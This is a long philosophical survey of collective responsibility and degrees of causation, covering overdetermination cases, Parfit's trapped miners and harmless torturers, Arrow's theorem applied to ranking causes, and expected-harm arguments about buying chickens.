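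Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, denies that groups are agents, but assigns their members a great deal of responsibility. In one example, ten men carry out a shared plan to beat someone to death. They strike equal blows, and the victim would have lived if any of them had held back. Ludwig argues that each man is as responsible as if he had killed the victim alone, because each intends the victim to die and relies on the others' blows in the way that a lone gunman relies on his gun. If each were responsible for only a tenth of a death, nobody would be responsible for the death they all intended, and they could reduce their responsibility further by recruiting more people. Each man is just as responsible if nine of them would have been enough, in the same way that a gunman who shoots his victim with two pistols at once is no less responsible if one would have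 been enough.

This is close to Zimmerman's argument about co-operating conditions, but it is more convincing for the gang than for the assassins in Hardy Victim, because each gang member made the others' blows part of his plan, while the assassins knew nothing about each other.

Ludwig extends his conclusion to people who have no shared plan. In his example, ten men independently fill an aquarium tank for a dollar a bucket. Each sees that a toddler has fallen in and will drown if they all carry on. They do, and Ludwig considers each man fully responsible for the death. But each man also watched a child drown without helping, and we would blame him severely for that even if he had never picked up a bucket. The example doesn't show how much of his responsibility comes from helping to fill the tank.

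Ludwig accepts that responsibility divides when a harm is divisible and the people who caused it didn't plan it together. If twenty bystanders each take $1,000 from an overturned armoured car, each is responsible for the loss of $1,000, not the whole $20,000. If thieves steal a larger sum as a team, however, he holds each responsible for all of it.

### Two buttons

On Kaiserman's view, A's responsibility is the same whether the other cause was a person or an accident. Sartorio's *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (2004) describes a case where this difference seems to matter.

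A dangerous chemical has leaked at a plant, and there will be an explosion unless two workers, Kim and Lee, press buttons in separate rooms at the same moment. They can't contact each other, but both know what they are supposed to do. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the explosion happens. In a second version, a machine is supposed to press Lee's button, but the button gets stuck. Kim keeps reading as before.

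Sartorio thinks that Kim is responsible for the explosion in the first version but not in the second. She uses the two versions to argue that we can be responsible for an outcome we did not cause:

1. Kim is responsible for the explosion when Lee also fails to press.
2. When the other button is stuck, Kim's failure to press does not cause the explosion.
3. If Kim's failure is not a cause when the button is stuck, it is not a cause when Lee fails to press.
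4. Nothing else that Kim did or failed to do caused the explosion.
5. So when Lee also fails to press, Kim is responsible for the explosion without having caused it.

The first premise is plausible because if Lee's failure excuses Kim, Kim's failure must also excuse Lee. Nobody would then be responsible for an explosion that happened only because both workers behaved badly.

To support the second premise, Sartorio compares Kim with someone who decides not to rescue a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have made the rescue impossible. This person is responsible for not trying, but did not cause the death. Sartorio rejects the reply that Kim's failure was a cause because pressing would have worked if the other button had not been stuck. Something similar would then apply to every obstacle, and she thinks almost any omission would cause almost anything. Her own failure to carry an umbrella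 in Wisconsin would be a cause of the death of a friend's plant in Argentina, because the plant would have lived if she had carried one and a man called Larry had been disposed to respond by flying to Argentina and watering it.

The third premise relies on the idea that Kim's causal powers can't depend on whether a person or a machine controls the other button. If two rocks hit a window together, whether the first is a cause of the damage doesn't depend on whether the second came from a person or a catapult.

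According to Sartorio, the explosion resulted from the workers' joint failure to press both buttons, which occurs if at least one of them fails to press. Kim's failure guarantees the joint failure, but Sartorio argues that it need not cause whatever the joint failure causes. In her example, a child cries because she has just learned that her grandfather will die one day. Unknown to her, he has already died. His death guarantees that he was mortal, but it didn't make her cry.

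Sartorio therefore rejects the principle that we are responsible only for outcomes we caused. She replaces it with the weaker principle that we are responsible for an outcome only if we are responsible for something that caused it. Kim and Lee are each responsible for their joint failure, and that failure caused the explosion.

Legal writers have generally given the opposite answer about such omissions. Hart and Honoré imagined two people who each fail in a duty to turn off a switch, where turning off both would have prevented a fire. They counted each omission as a cause. Wright agrees, but courts sometimes count only one of two omissions. In Saunders System v Adams, an Alabama case from 1928, a car rental company had not repaired a car's brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. The court held that the company's failure was not a cause. Wright argues that brakes matter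 only when someone tries to use them, so the driver's failure preempted the company's. Neither switch depends on the other in this way, so both omissions are causes. The same is true of Kim's and Lee's buttons.

This reasoning conflicts with Sartorio's second premise, because Kim's button doesn't depend on the stuck one either. But Wright can explain why the stuck button seems to excuse Kim. Courts generally don't hold a wrongdoer liable for an injury that would have happened anyway without anyone's wrongdoing, which may be the case with a jammed button. They do if the other sufficient cause was also wrongful, as Lee's failure was.

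Wright's account also avoids making every omission a cause, since no causal generalization about how plants survive mentions umbrellas. However, it seems to imply that the failure to rescue the child was a cause of the death, because the sharks would have had an effect only if someone had jumped in. This is awkward, though less so if causing a death isn't enough to make someone liable for it.

Wright's explanation fits well with Individualism. Kim could be equally responsible in both versions but liable in only one, since liability can depend on what other people did. Sartorio's view is harder to reconcile with Individualism, because Kim's responsibility depends on whether the other failure was human or mechanical. But it does not support the pie fallacy either, because on her view a second wrongdoer makes Kim more responsible than a mechanical fault would.

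### How people divide responsibility

People don't always treat responsibility as a fixed total. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found in 2011 that the percentages of responsibility people assign to members of a group can add up to more than 100.

Other experiments examine how people's judgements depend on the way individual efforts combine. In *Spreading the blame*, a 2010 paper by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado, participants played repeated rounds of a game with three computer players. Each player counted triangles in complex diagrams, and a rule combined their answers into a group result. There were three versions of the rule, and each participant played under one. After every round, participants assigned responsibility for the result to each player. Their assignments varied with the rule, which suggests that they were not judging only how well each player had counted.

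Halpern cites this as some evidence that people use something like the measure he developed with Chockler. But he adds that Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado argued in 2012 that people also consider how many ways someone's act could become decisive. In the unanimous five-member committee where the vote of either voter 1 or any three of the others was enough to secure the result, each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. However, there are six ways to change two votes so that voter 1 becomes decisive, and only three ways for each of the others. Someone who considers this will probably hold voter 1 more responsible.

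When people judge responsibility, they may also consider the situation before anyone acted. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) distinguishes pivotality, which is whether a person made a difference to the outcome, from criticality, which is how important the person seemed for the outcome beforehand. It discusses a real siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister in the brain, heart and liver. Each wound could have killed him, so no single shot passes the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern's measure still gives each shot a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because it considers whether the shot would have been pivotal in changed circumstances.

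Criticality can distinguish people who are equally close to being pivotal. Suppose a quiz team wins only if Dana answers correctly and at least one of Eli and Finn does too. All three get their questions wrong. For each of them to become pivotal, one other answer would have to change, so each has a degree of 1/2. But Dana was more critical, because the team could have won without Eli or without Finn, but not without her. If criticality matters, people should hold Dana more responsible for the loss. Lagnado and colleagues report that a model with both factors explains earlier findings, and that a new experiment that varied both factors supports it.

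Responsibility can also fall on both the person who decides on an act and the one who carries it out. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) suggests that people hold the second person partly responsible because that person knows the act's purpose and directly causes the outcome. These reasons concern the person's own relation to the outcome, as Individualism requires, rather than how much responsibility is left over from the decider.

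To find out whether people commit the pie fallacy, we would need to know why someone's rating falls when another person is involved. The reason might be that the other person is responsible, or that their act was necessary. The experiments by Kominsky and colleagues come close to separating these explanations, although participants rated causes rather than responsibility. Billy's breaking a rule lowered Suzy's rating only when the motion detector needed both of them. If participants had been dividing a fixed total between the two, it should have lowered her rating in either case. An unlikely dice roll had the same effect on the rating of a coin flip, even though dice can't be responsible for anything. Both results fit Kaiserman's account better than the idea that people divide a fixed total.

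## The case against degrees of causation

Causal contribution can be measured only if causation comes in degrees, and some philosophers deny that it does. They agree that several people can cause one death, but think it makes no sense to call one of them more of a cause than another.

### Moore's scalar causation

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended degrees of causation in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009). He thinks liability should depend on a real relation between acts and harms, which judges have to discover and can't adjust to suit policy. In his view this relation is "scalar", meaning it can hold to a greater or lesser extent. In *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (2013), Beebee separates two claims in Moore's book.

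One way to rank causes is by the size of their influence. When two defendants each strike a victim, who then bleeds to death, Moore thinks the blow that drew more blood was more of a cause of the death.

The other claim is that causation weakens along a chain. Moore holds that its strength falls in proportion to the number of events it passes through. Suppose you lose business because I revealed your trade secrets. You would not have lost it if Caesar had never crossed the Rubicon, but Moore thinks Caesar's contribution is far too small to count.

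Moore wants to use these claims to replace legal rules that he thinks have no basis in causation. One of his cases is like that of the speeding taxi and the falling tree, except that a streetcar driver speeds early in his journey and the tree injures a passenger. Moore agrees that the speeding is too remote from the injury for liability, but only because so many events lie between them. He also argues that a later wrongdoer's act lengthens a causal chain rather than breaking it, and so reduces the responsibility of anyone who acted earlier. Someone who lures a victim into an alley for a killer is therefore a cause of the death, though usually less of one than the killer.

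Beebee objects that we can't count the events in a chain. A wedding contains hymns and vows, a hymn contains verses, and the bride's entrance contains individual steps. Unless there is a principled place to stop dividing, infinitely many events separate any cause from its effect. Moore's proposal that causal influence runs out along a chain also fits badly with existing law. A New Zealand tribunal hears Maori claims about government policies dating back to 1840, so the proposal would apparently have to allow causal influence to last 170 years in those cases but run out during a streetcar ride in another.

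Moore has a possible answer to the New Zealand example. As Demirtas reports, he holds that a cause that starts with a massive influence can weaken and still outweigh a nearer one, and colonial land policy might be such a cause. But we would then need to measure that initial influence, and Beebee points out that Moore offers no way to do so. Energy is a poor measure, because the politician who launched a weapon by pressing a button supplied very little of it. Blood loss isn't a general measure either, because a punch can kill without drawing blood. Moore could say that the amount of causation is a basic fact that nothing else explains, but a court comparing two accomplices could then rely only on its intuitions.

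Other critics object to what degrees of causation seem to imply about praise and blame. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, concludes that Moore's scalar notion of causation produces counterintuitive results. Demirtas illustrates this kind of objection with ten teenagers who push a boulder off a trapped climber. Moving it takes all ten, and they all push as hard as they can, but one is slightly stronger than the rest. She seems to be more of a cause of the rescue, yet it would be odd to praise her more. Demirtas replies that the odd result also depends on the proportionality principle, so we could give up that principle and keep degrees of causation.

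### Sartorio's argument

Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, thinks the problem with degrees of causation is that we have too many ways to measure them. She criticizes a popular argument that civilians in war are immune from attack because they contribute so little to the threat their country poses.

Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, uses a recipe to explain the problem. You make a bean dish with black beans, although any other kind would have worked. The dish also needs cilantro, which no other herb could replace. The beans are the more substantial ingredient and come closer to being sufficient for the dish, while the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio thinks that closeness to sufficiency and closeness to necessity are equally plausible measures of contribution, and that there is no principled way to decide which ingredient contributed more overall. She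 concludes that the question makes no sense, and that to be a cause is to make some contribution or other, together with the other causes.

On this view, causation only appears to come in degrees, and we can explain why. According to Illari and colleagues, the general strategy is to treat an apparent difference in causation as a difference in something else, such as effort or how close each cause comes to being sufficient for the harm.

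In one of Sartorio's own examples, three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's liquid pollutes the lake, Y's evaporates completely, and Z's evaporates except for one drop. X and Z are both causes of the pollution, but X seems more culpable for it. Sartorio notes that if causal contribution doesn't come in degrees, X and Z are equally culpable. One drop would then make as much difference to culpability, compared with Y, as ten litres, which is hard to believe.

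Demirtas objects that we don't usually call something an illusion because the criteria for it conflict. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which acts are right, and hardly anyone infers that rightness is an illusion. The comparison is not quite fair to Sartorio, though. If a utilitarian and a Kantian disagree about an act, at least one of them is wrong. But the beans were closer to sufficient and the cilantro was closer to necessary, and it is unclear what two people who accept both claims could still be disagreeing about.

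A better reply may be to accept both measures. Illari and colleagues report that Joshua Goh did so in 2023, arguing that the measures are incommensurable. Beans and cilantro can then each contribute more in one respect, with no fact about which contributes more overall. Sartorio had considered this answer for a pair of shootings and called it "unhelpful". It doesn't help anyone who wants to rank civilians and soldiers by their contributions to a war. But it still lets us rank two causes whenever one is ahead in every respect, as X is ahead of Z, so it is better than having no degrees at all.

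### The argument from practice

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, also reject degrees of causation. One view they oppose is Kaiserman's, that causes differ only in how much they contribute to a causing. Beebee had helped defend this view in a paper with him five years earlier. They do not dispute general claims, such as that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity, and deny only that token causation comes in degrees.

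They set aside one way of arguing for degrees, which is to find the correct theory of causation and show that it entails them. Lewis's theory of influence might do this, although Goh (2020) argues that it gives the wrong degrees. Baron and colleagues concentrate on an argument from our practices:

1. Some practice, such as holding one wrongdoer more responsible than another for the same outcome, is reasonable.
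2. The practice is reasonable only if causation comes in degrees.
3. So causation comes in degrees.

The practice could also be legal, such as making one defendant pay more than another, or scientific, such as asking which policy contributed most to pandemic deaths. Baron and colleagues accept that these practices are reasonable but reject the second step, because other things that come in degrees can justify the practices.

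One of these is the amount of harm. X is more culpable than Z for polluting the lake because X caused more pollution. Here "more" describes the pollution, not the causing. Similarly, if a company goes bankrupt after one director loses it $1 million and another loses it $100,000, we can hold the first director more responsible because he caused more of the losses.

The person who does more harm isn't always more responsible. Perhaps the director who lost $1 million made a slip that many directors make, while his colleague took out unauthorised loans without any checks. If we think the colleague is more liable, we can say this is because he was more negligent. Degrees of causation would not obviously explain this, since he lost much less money.

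If two people beat someone to death, neither can have caused more of the death than the other, because a death doesn't come in amounts. But one of them may have hit harder or done more of the planning, and we can base our judgement of each person's responsibility on that.

Closeness to necessity can also explain differences in culpability directly. Suppose three bullies tease a classmate. Neither of the others would take part unless the ringleader goaded them, and the third bully joins in only if at least one of the other two goads him. If we think the ringleader is the most culpable and the third bully the least, we could say that the ringleader was the biggest cause because he was closest to being necessary. But we could also explain his greater culpability by his closeness to necessity alone, without calling him the biggest cause.

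Baron and colleagues call this "cutting out the middleman" and think it always works. Anyone who says that one act was more of a cause than another must be able to say why, and that reason can also explain the difference in responsibility.

Demirtas anticipated alternative explanations of this sort and replied that degrees of causation explain many practices at once, while the alternatives would have little in common. This would be a good reason to prefer degrees of causation if they were a single quantity, but Demirtas defends their existence without choosing a measure. If we have to measure causation by necessity for the bullies and by something else for the directors, the phrase "more of a cause" does little to unify the explanations.

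A more serious worry is that the strategy proves too much. If causation consists in counterfactual dependence, the same reasoning would let us drop causation itself and talk only about dependence. Baron and colleagues accept this and say they have so far shown only that we can do without degrees, so they need a further argument that we should.

### Who contributed most to the paper?

Their example is the writing of their own paper. Suppose author A did almost no work but had an idea without which the paper might not exist. Author B put in the most hours, but on tasks such as the bibliography, which someone else could have done. Author C wrote most of the words.

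A came closest to being necessary for the paper, B perhaps came closest to being sufficient, and C wrote the most words. These facts matter for different purposes. The others may owe A the most gratitude, and they may also expect A to do the rewriting because A had done so little until then. To say who contributed more, we have to specify more of what, and Baron and colleagues think that "more causing" is not an answer.

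Baron and colleagues list many candidates for degrees of causation, including necessity, sufficiency, closeness in time and the amount of energy transferred. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) adds another by grading causation according to how normal various situations are. Baron and colleagues think that calling any one of these *the* degree of causation wrongly suggests that it matters more than the rest.

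Kaiserman accepted in 2018 that we might be measuring "different things" when we call one event more of a cause than another, and that no measure is better than the others except for particular uses. Baron and colleagues ask why all of these should count as degrees of causation. If causation is counterfactual dependence, for example, the amount of energy transferred seems to be a degree of something else. Positing a separate kind of causation for each measure would be far more radical than the usual view that there are two kinds, production and difference-making.

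This objection to pluralism seems too strong. Demirtas suggests that one idea of causation could determine whether something is a cause, and another how much of a cause it is. Size also has several measures. One town can be larger than another by population but smaller by area, and we still accept that towns differ in size. However, a pluralist must choose a measure before using degrees of causation to divide responsibility, and the reason for that choice will have to come from outside the theory of causation.

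### The argument from aggregation

One might hope to avoid the choice by combining all the measures into an overall ranking of causes. Baron and colleagues argue that this can't be done in an acceptable way:

1. Overall degrees of causation must give a single ranking of an outcome's causes, because they are supposed to determine who is more responsible.
2. How much of a cause something is overall depends on several different measures.
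3. No method of combining the measures into a ranking meets all the conditions that such a method plausibly should.
4. So there are no degrees of causation.

The third step relies on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, about turning the preferences of individual voters into a preference for society. Baron and colleagues put measures of causation in place of the voters, and causes in place of the options. The overall ranking has to be complete, so that of any two causes, one is at least as much of a cause as the other. It also has to be transitive. If the first cause is at least as much of a cause as the second, and the second as the third, then the first must be at least as much of a cause as the third. In causal terms, Arrow's conditions are as follows:

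- **Unrestricted domain:** The method gives an overall ranking however the separate measures rank the causes.
- **Weak Pareto:** If one cause is ahead of another on every measure, it is ahead overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** The overall order of two causes depends only on how those two compare on each measure, and not on how either compares with a third cause.
- **No dictator:** No single measure determines the overall order in every case.

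As *Graph Aggregation* (2016) explains, when there are three or more things to rank, no method can satisfy all of these requirements.

The bullies show how the trouble arises. Suppose they drive their classmate out of the school. The ringleader started it, the lookout kept watch for teachers, and the third bully, the follower, did most of the teasing. We rank them on three measures:

| Measure | Most | Middle | Least |
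|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to necessity | Ringleader | Lookout | Follower |
| Amount of teasing | Follower | Ringleader | Lookout |
| Time spent | Lookout | Follower | Ringleader |

The obvious method is to rank one bully above another if he is ahead on at least two of the three measures. The ringleader is then above the lookout, because he is ahead on necessity and teasing. The lookout is above the follower, because he is ahead on necessity and time. But the follower is above the ringleader, because he is ahead on teasing and time. The ranking is circular, so there is no biggest cause.

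We could instead give two points for first place on each measure, one for second and none for third. All three bullies then get three points, which avoids the circle. But suppose the follower had gone home early and spent the least time. The ringleader would move up to second place on that measure and have four points, while the lookout would still have three. The ringleader would then be more of a cause than the lookout, although nothing about either of them had changed. This method violates independence, and the example shows why Baron and colleagues want to keep that condition.

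They defend the other conditions more briefly. Weak Pareto is almost a platitude. Restricting the domain would leave some sets of causes without a ranking. If one measure were a dictator, we might as well say that degree of causation is that measure. They think the best response is to give up completeness and accept that some causes are not comparable. But degrees of causation were meant to show who is more responsible, and we can't always determine that from an incomplete ordering.

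There are at least two ways to resist the argument. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, who argue that closeness to sufficiency is the right measure, can accept a dictator. They would deny that causation has several dimensions to combine, so Arrow's theorem does not threaten their view. They have to answer the example of the co-authors instead.

Arrow's theorem assumes that we use only the order of the causes on each measure, but we could also use the size of the gaps between them. If the ringleader was far harder to replace than the others, and all three spent almost the same time on the bullying, we could score each bully on each measure, add up the scores and put the ringleader first. This can satisfy Arrow's conditions as long as independence allows us to compare any two bullies by their scores and not just their order. But we would have to decide how many minutes of keeping watch should count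 as much as a given closeness to necessity, and different answers can produce different rankings. Nothing about causation seems to determine the right answer. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an overall ranking, but we would have to choose the weights ourselves.

### Would degrees of responsibility disappear too?

Responsibility also seems to have several dimensions, so the same argument might show that no one is ever more responsible than anyone else. Baron and colleagues reply that there are many varieties of responsibility, including legal, moral and fiduciary, and that we don't generally combine them into one overall kind.

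That is true, but moral responsibility also has several dimensions. On Kaiserman's account, it depends on the agent's causal contribution, the agent's control, and what the agent could foresee. One polluter may have had more control over a discharge while another could better foresee the damage. To rank polluters by moral responsibility, we have to combine these dimensions, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

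The reply also fits badly with the first step of the argument. Baron and colleagues defend that step by saying that punishment depends on who is "most responsible overall", so degrees of causation must give an overall ranking. If responsibility has no complete ranking, it is unclear why causation needs one. An incomplete ordering of causes could contribute to an incomplete ordering of responsibility, and we could still say that X is more responsible than Z for polluting the lake. If responsibility does have a complete ranking, there must be an acceptable way to combine its dimensions, and we would need to know why the same method can't work for causation.

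Baron and colleagues add that overall rankings of responsibility matter only "where those exist". But with this qualification, the argument works only against people who expect degrees of causation to rank every pair of causes, so it does not affect Goh's view.

### Degrees without a single ranking

Illari and colleagues, who reply to Sartorio and to Baron and colleagues in a 2026 preprint, also deny that degrees of causation need a unique measure. They argue that scientists need degrees because most outcomes have many causes. A British government map of the causes of obesity, for example, has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. A list of everything that contributed to one town's obesity rate would be of little use without some idea of which factors contributed most.

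The lack of an agreed measure need not matter for this purpose. Nutritionists disagree about how to score a healthy diet, but they agree that a poor diet causes chronic disease. Someone with diabetes might want to know how much a walk affected the probability, timing or severity of a low blood sugar episode. These are different measures, and the patient can use whichever suits the decision.

Baron and colleagues could accept almost all of this, since they already believe in the probabilities and the timing and object only to calling them degrees of causation. The two groups disagree even less about responsibility, because Illari and colleagues agree that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility. Their defence of degrees of causation therefore doesn't support using a measure of causal contribution to work out a polluter's share of the blame.

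### What people's ratings express

Another argument for degrees of causation is that people seem to believe in them. When psychologists ask participants to rate how far they agree that something caused an outcome, many choose a number in the middle of the scale. Baron and colleagues suggest that these participants may simply be unsure whether it was a cause.

Kevin O'Neill and four colleagues tested this explanation in *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022). They first reanalysed data from four earlier studies and found that most ratings were close to all or nothing, with some in between. Their poster on an earlier stage of the work, *Are causal judgments graded?*, describes three clusters of ratings, for causes, non-causes and something intermediate. Ratings rounded to three levels still accounted for 92 to 95 per cent of the variation. This gives little support to the idea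 that people have a finely graded scale in mind.

Their first new experiment supported the explanation that Baron and colleagues favour. People who felt unsure tended to give intermediate ratings, while those who felt confident tended to give ratings nearer the ends of the scale.

The second experiment counts against it. Participants read about businesses that dumped waste, with versions differing in the number of businesses and whether one was enough to cause contamination. According to Illari and colleagues, people rated each business as less of a cause when there were more of them, but were no less confident. Some were completely confident that a business was a weak cause. Confidence explained part of the variation in the ratings, but it did not fully account for the effects of normality, the number of causes or their interaction.

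Confidence and causal strength are also hard to separate because the same things can affect both. *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2021) found in a study with 3,020 participants that an event's normality also influences people's confidence in their causal judgements.

Baron and colleagues cite the 2022 study as evidence that intermediate ratings express uncertainty, but its results only partly support this reading. Some people do seem to think that one cause can be weaker than another. This doesn't refute Sartorio, who accepts that causation appears to come in degrees but argues that the appearance is misleading. However, she can't explain that appearance merely as uncertainty about what caused what.

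## Harms from many acts when no single act makes a difference

Some contributions to a harm are so small that they seem not to matter, whether or not causation comes in degrees. Someone who drives to work adds a little carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, but it is hard to believe that any flood or drought would have been milder if she had taken the bus. The same is true of every other driver, although their emissions together do great damage.

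We can ask what reason this driver has, before she sets out, to take the bus, and whether, after a flood, she is one of the people responsible for it. The answers can differ. A man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger has a very strong reason not to pull the trigger, but if he pulls it and the gun doesn't go off, he isn't responsible for a death.

### The trapped miners

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that we choose badly if we assume, as is natural, that each contributor produces a share of the total. In his example, floodwater is rising around a hundred miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform. You and four others could go there, but you could instead save ten people elsewhere by yourself.

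If all five of you stand on the platform and share the credit equally, each of you saves 20 lives. Since you could save only ten people elsewhere, you should apparently join the others. But the other four would save the miners without you, so joining them would save no one extra and leave those ten people to die.

We could correct your share by subtracting whatever you take from the others' shares. Each of the four others would save 25 people without you but only 20 with you, so joining them reduces their combined share by 20. Subtracting this from your own share of 20 leaves zero, so you should save the ten instead.

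This correction fails in a second case, where only four people can reach the platform and you could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is 25 lives, so it seems you should leave, even though a hundred miners would then die. To get the right answer, we also have to count the 75 lives you enable the other three to save.

| Lives credited to you if you join | Five rescuers, four enough | Four rescuers, all necessary |
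|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 20 | 25 |
| Minus what the others lose | 0 | 25 |
| Plus what the others gain | 0 | 100 |
| Lives you could save elsewhere | 10 | 50 |

These figures are no longer shares, because four people each get credit for a hundred lives, and there were only a hundred miners. Parfit accepts this, since each of them did save a hundred lives with the others' help. We may as well ask directly how many more people live if you join, because that is all the corrected figure measures.

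Other ways of dividing a fixed total lead to the same bad choice. The Shapley value, for example, also credits each of the five rescuers with 20 lives. This doesn't count against using it to divide a reward among them afterwards, but a rescuer can't use it to decide where to go.

### What a set of acts does

Asking how many more people live if you join applies the but-for test, and it has the same problem with overdetermination. Parfit discusses a case like Two Assassins, where neither shooter makes the outcome worse, and thinks it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He proposes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

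We then need to know which acts belong to the set. Parfit holds that people together cause a harm if they form the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. This is close to Mackie's test of a cluster of acts, which had the drawback of counting a preempted backup as a cause. Parfit accepts a similar result. In one of his cases, X tricks someone into drinking a poison that causes a painful death, and Y kills the victim painlessly before it takes effect. The smallest group contains both X and Y, and Parfit thinks both act wrongly. This is easier to accept as a claim about wrongdoing than about what killed the victim.

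The rule can also leave out the person who does the killing. Suppose X poisons someone, and Y then kills the victim before the poison does. Y does this only because it is an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else's life and the victim is about to die in agony anyway. Y would not have killed the victim if X had not poisoned him, so X alone is the smallest group. Parfit concludes that Y acts rightly and that X is "the real murderer".

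If five people stand on the miners' platform, there is no single smallest group, because any two of them could have stopped the lift by stepping off. Parfit therefore turns to what people believe, and says that you have no moral reason to join a group that benefits others if you think it is already large enough.

He states this limit only for benefits. If it also applied to harms, an assassin who knew that someone else was about to shoot the victim would have no reason not to shoot. If it doesn't, we need to explain why joining a superfluous rescue is pointless while joining a superfluous killing is wrong.

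### The harmless torturers

In Parfit's best-known example, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No victim can feel the effect of a single turn, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

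Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as he did in the past. One of two explanations he considers is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If so, each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand victims, and the total is as much as he used to inflict on one.

Parfit defends the idea of unnoticeable pain by asking what follows if we reject it. The pain after one turn would be no worse than before it, the pain after two turns no worse than after one, and so on. If "no worse than" carries over from one step to the next, the pain after a thousand turns is no worse than at the start, which is absurd. Anyone who rejects unnoticeable pain would therefore have to deny that "no worse than" carries over in this way.

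The other explanation is that the torturers together inflict great suffering. Parfit prefers to rely on this one because of a case in which only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in as much pain, from natural causes, as five hundred turns would produce, and the torturer presses his button once. Parfit is inclined to think the torturer acts wrongly, but he knows that many people disagree. If they are right, the sum of tiny effects can't be what makes the torturers' acts wrong when all of them come to work, since the lone torturer's act has the same effects.

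Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees that we should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but finds Parfit's main arguments for this highly questionable. The appeal to groups does have a gap, because even if each torturer belongs to a group that does harm, he can reply that his leaving it would help nobody.

### A small chance of a large effect

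Often an act only seems to make no difference. Parfit considers an American voter who has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. There were then about two hundred million Americans. If the better candidate's victory would benefit them by an average amount b, the expected benefit of the vote is

(1 / 100,000,000) × 200,000,000 × b = 2b

The vote is therefore worthwhile if b is more than half of what it costs to cast it.

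*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) extends this reasoning to most cases of collective harm. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases seem to have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise in miserable conditions. But each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so on average, buying one chicken causes one more to suffer (1/25 × 25 = 1). The average is the same if the butcher orders 100 chickens after every 100 sales, because the chance of triggering an order falls to 1 in 100.

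Kagan points out that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on whether the customer is the 25th. If the butcher sells exactly 50 chickens in a day, he would have placed a smaller order had any one of the customers not bought a chicken. But if he sells 67, no single purchase affects the order, not even the 50th, because the next customer would have taken that place. A customer who has no idea how many chickens the butcher will sell should assume a 1 in 25 chance that the total will be a multiple of 25.

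Kagan assumes that the chicken suffers more than the customer enjoys eating it, so the expected result of buying it is bad. But he accepts that if you know for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today, your purchase can't affect the order, and a consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their results) has no objection to it on that ground.

This reasoning is harder to apply to the torturers, because no turn of the switch seems to have even a chance of mattering. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. Suppose we ask a victim after each turn whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change after some turn, and that turn made a difference he could perceive. This argument is less convincing than the one about the chickens, because there may be a stretch between comfort and pain where the victim is unsure what to say, and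 he might change his answer without feeling any different.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts that there are thresholds but denies that we can work out the chance of crossing one so easily. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For each purchase to produce one extra T-shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of pushing sales above 18,000. Given his sales record, the real chance is far smaller.

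Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble Richard's business. Some meat always passes its sell-by date and ends up as dog food, and this slack absorbs small changes in demand. A little slack is enough, as long as we can rely on it. Even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, the cost of feed and the land available would have more influence on how many cattle ranchers keep.

The T-shirts do show that Kagan's result depends on more than arithmetic. But slack has this effect only if we have reason to think sales will stay well away from a threshold. A butcher who always keeps five spare chickens still has to replace the ones he sells, so the spares change when he orders but not how many he orders in the long run. Whether meat is more like Richard's T-shirts or the butcher's chickens is an empirical question.

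Alastair Norcross, who gave an earlier version of the chicken argument, replies that complex supply chains do not undermine it, and that quite different figures could still justify refusing to buy meat. Suppose the chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens is only 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is then one fortieth of a chicken's suffering (25/1,000). Buying the chicken would still do more harm than good on average if the chicken's suffering is more than forty times as great as the customer's pleasure.

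This reasoning is about deciding what to do before the results are known. On a day when the butcher sells 67 chickens, each customer may have had a good reason not to buy one, but no single purchase changed how many chickens suffered.

### Helping without making a difference

Some acts may have no chance of making a difference. In another of Parfit's examples, ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand thirsty men are in the desert. A cart will take whatever water people contribute and share it equally among the men. One pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, which we can assume is too little for him to notice.

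Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that to explain why you should add your pint, we have to show that it could help. Otherwise you can fairly ask why you should give it away. But Nefsky denies that helping requires making a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes causal contributions that make progress towards an outcome from superfluous ones, such as a pint that makes a full cart overflow. A pint poured into a half-empty cart can be progress towards relieving the men's thirst, even if none of them would notice its absence.

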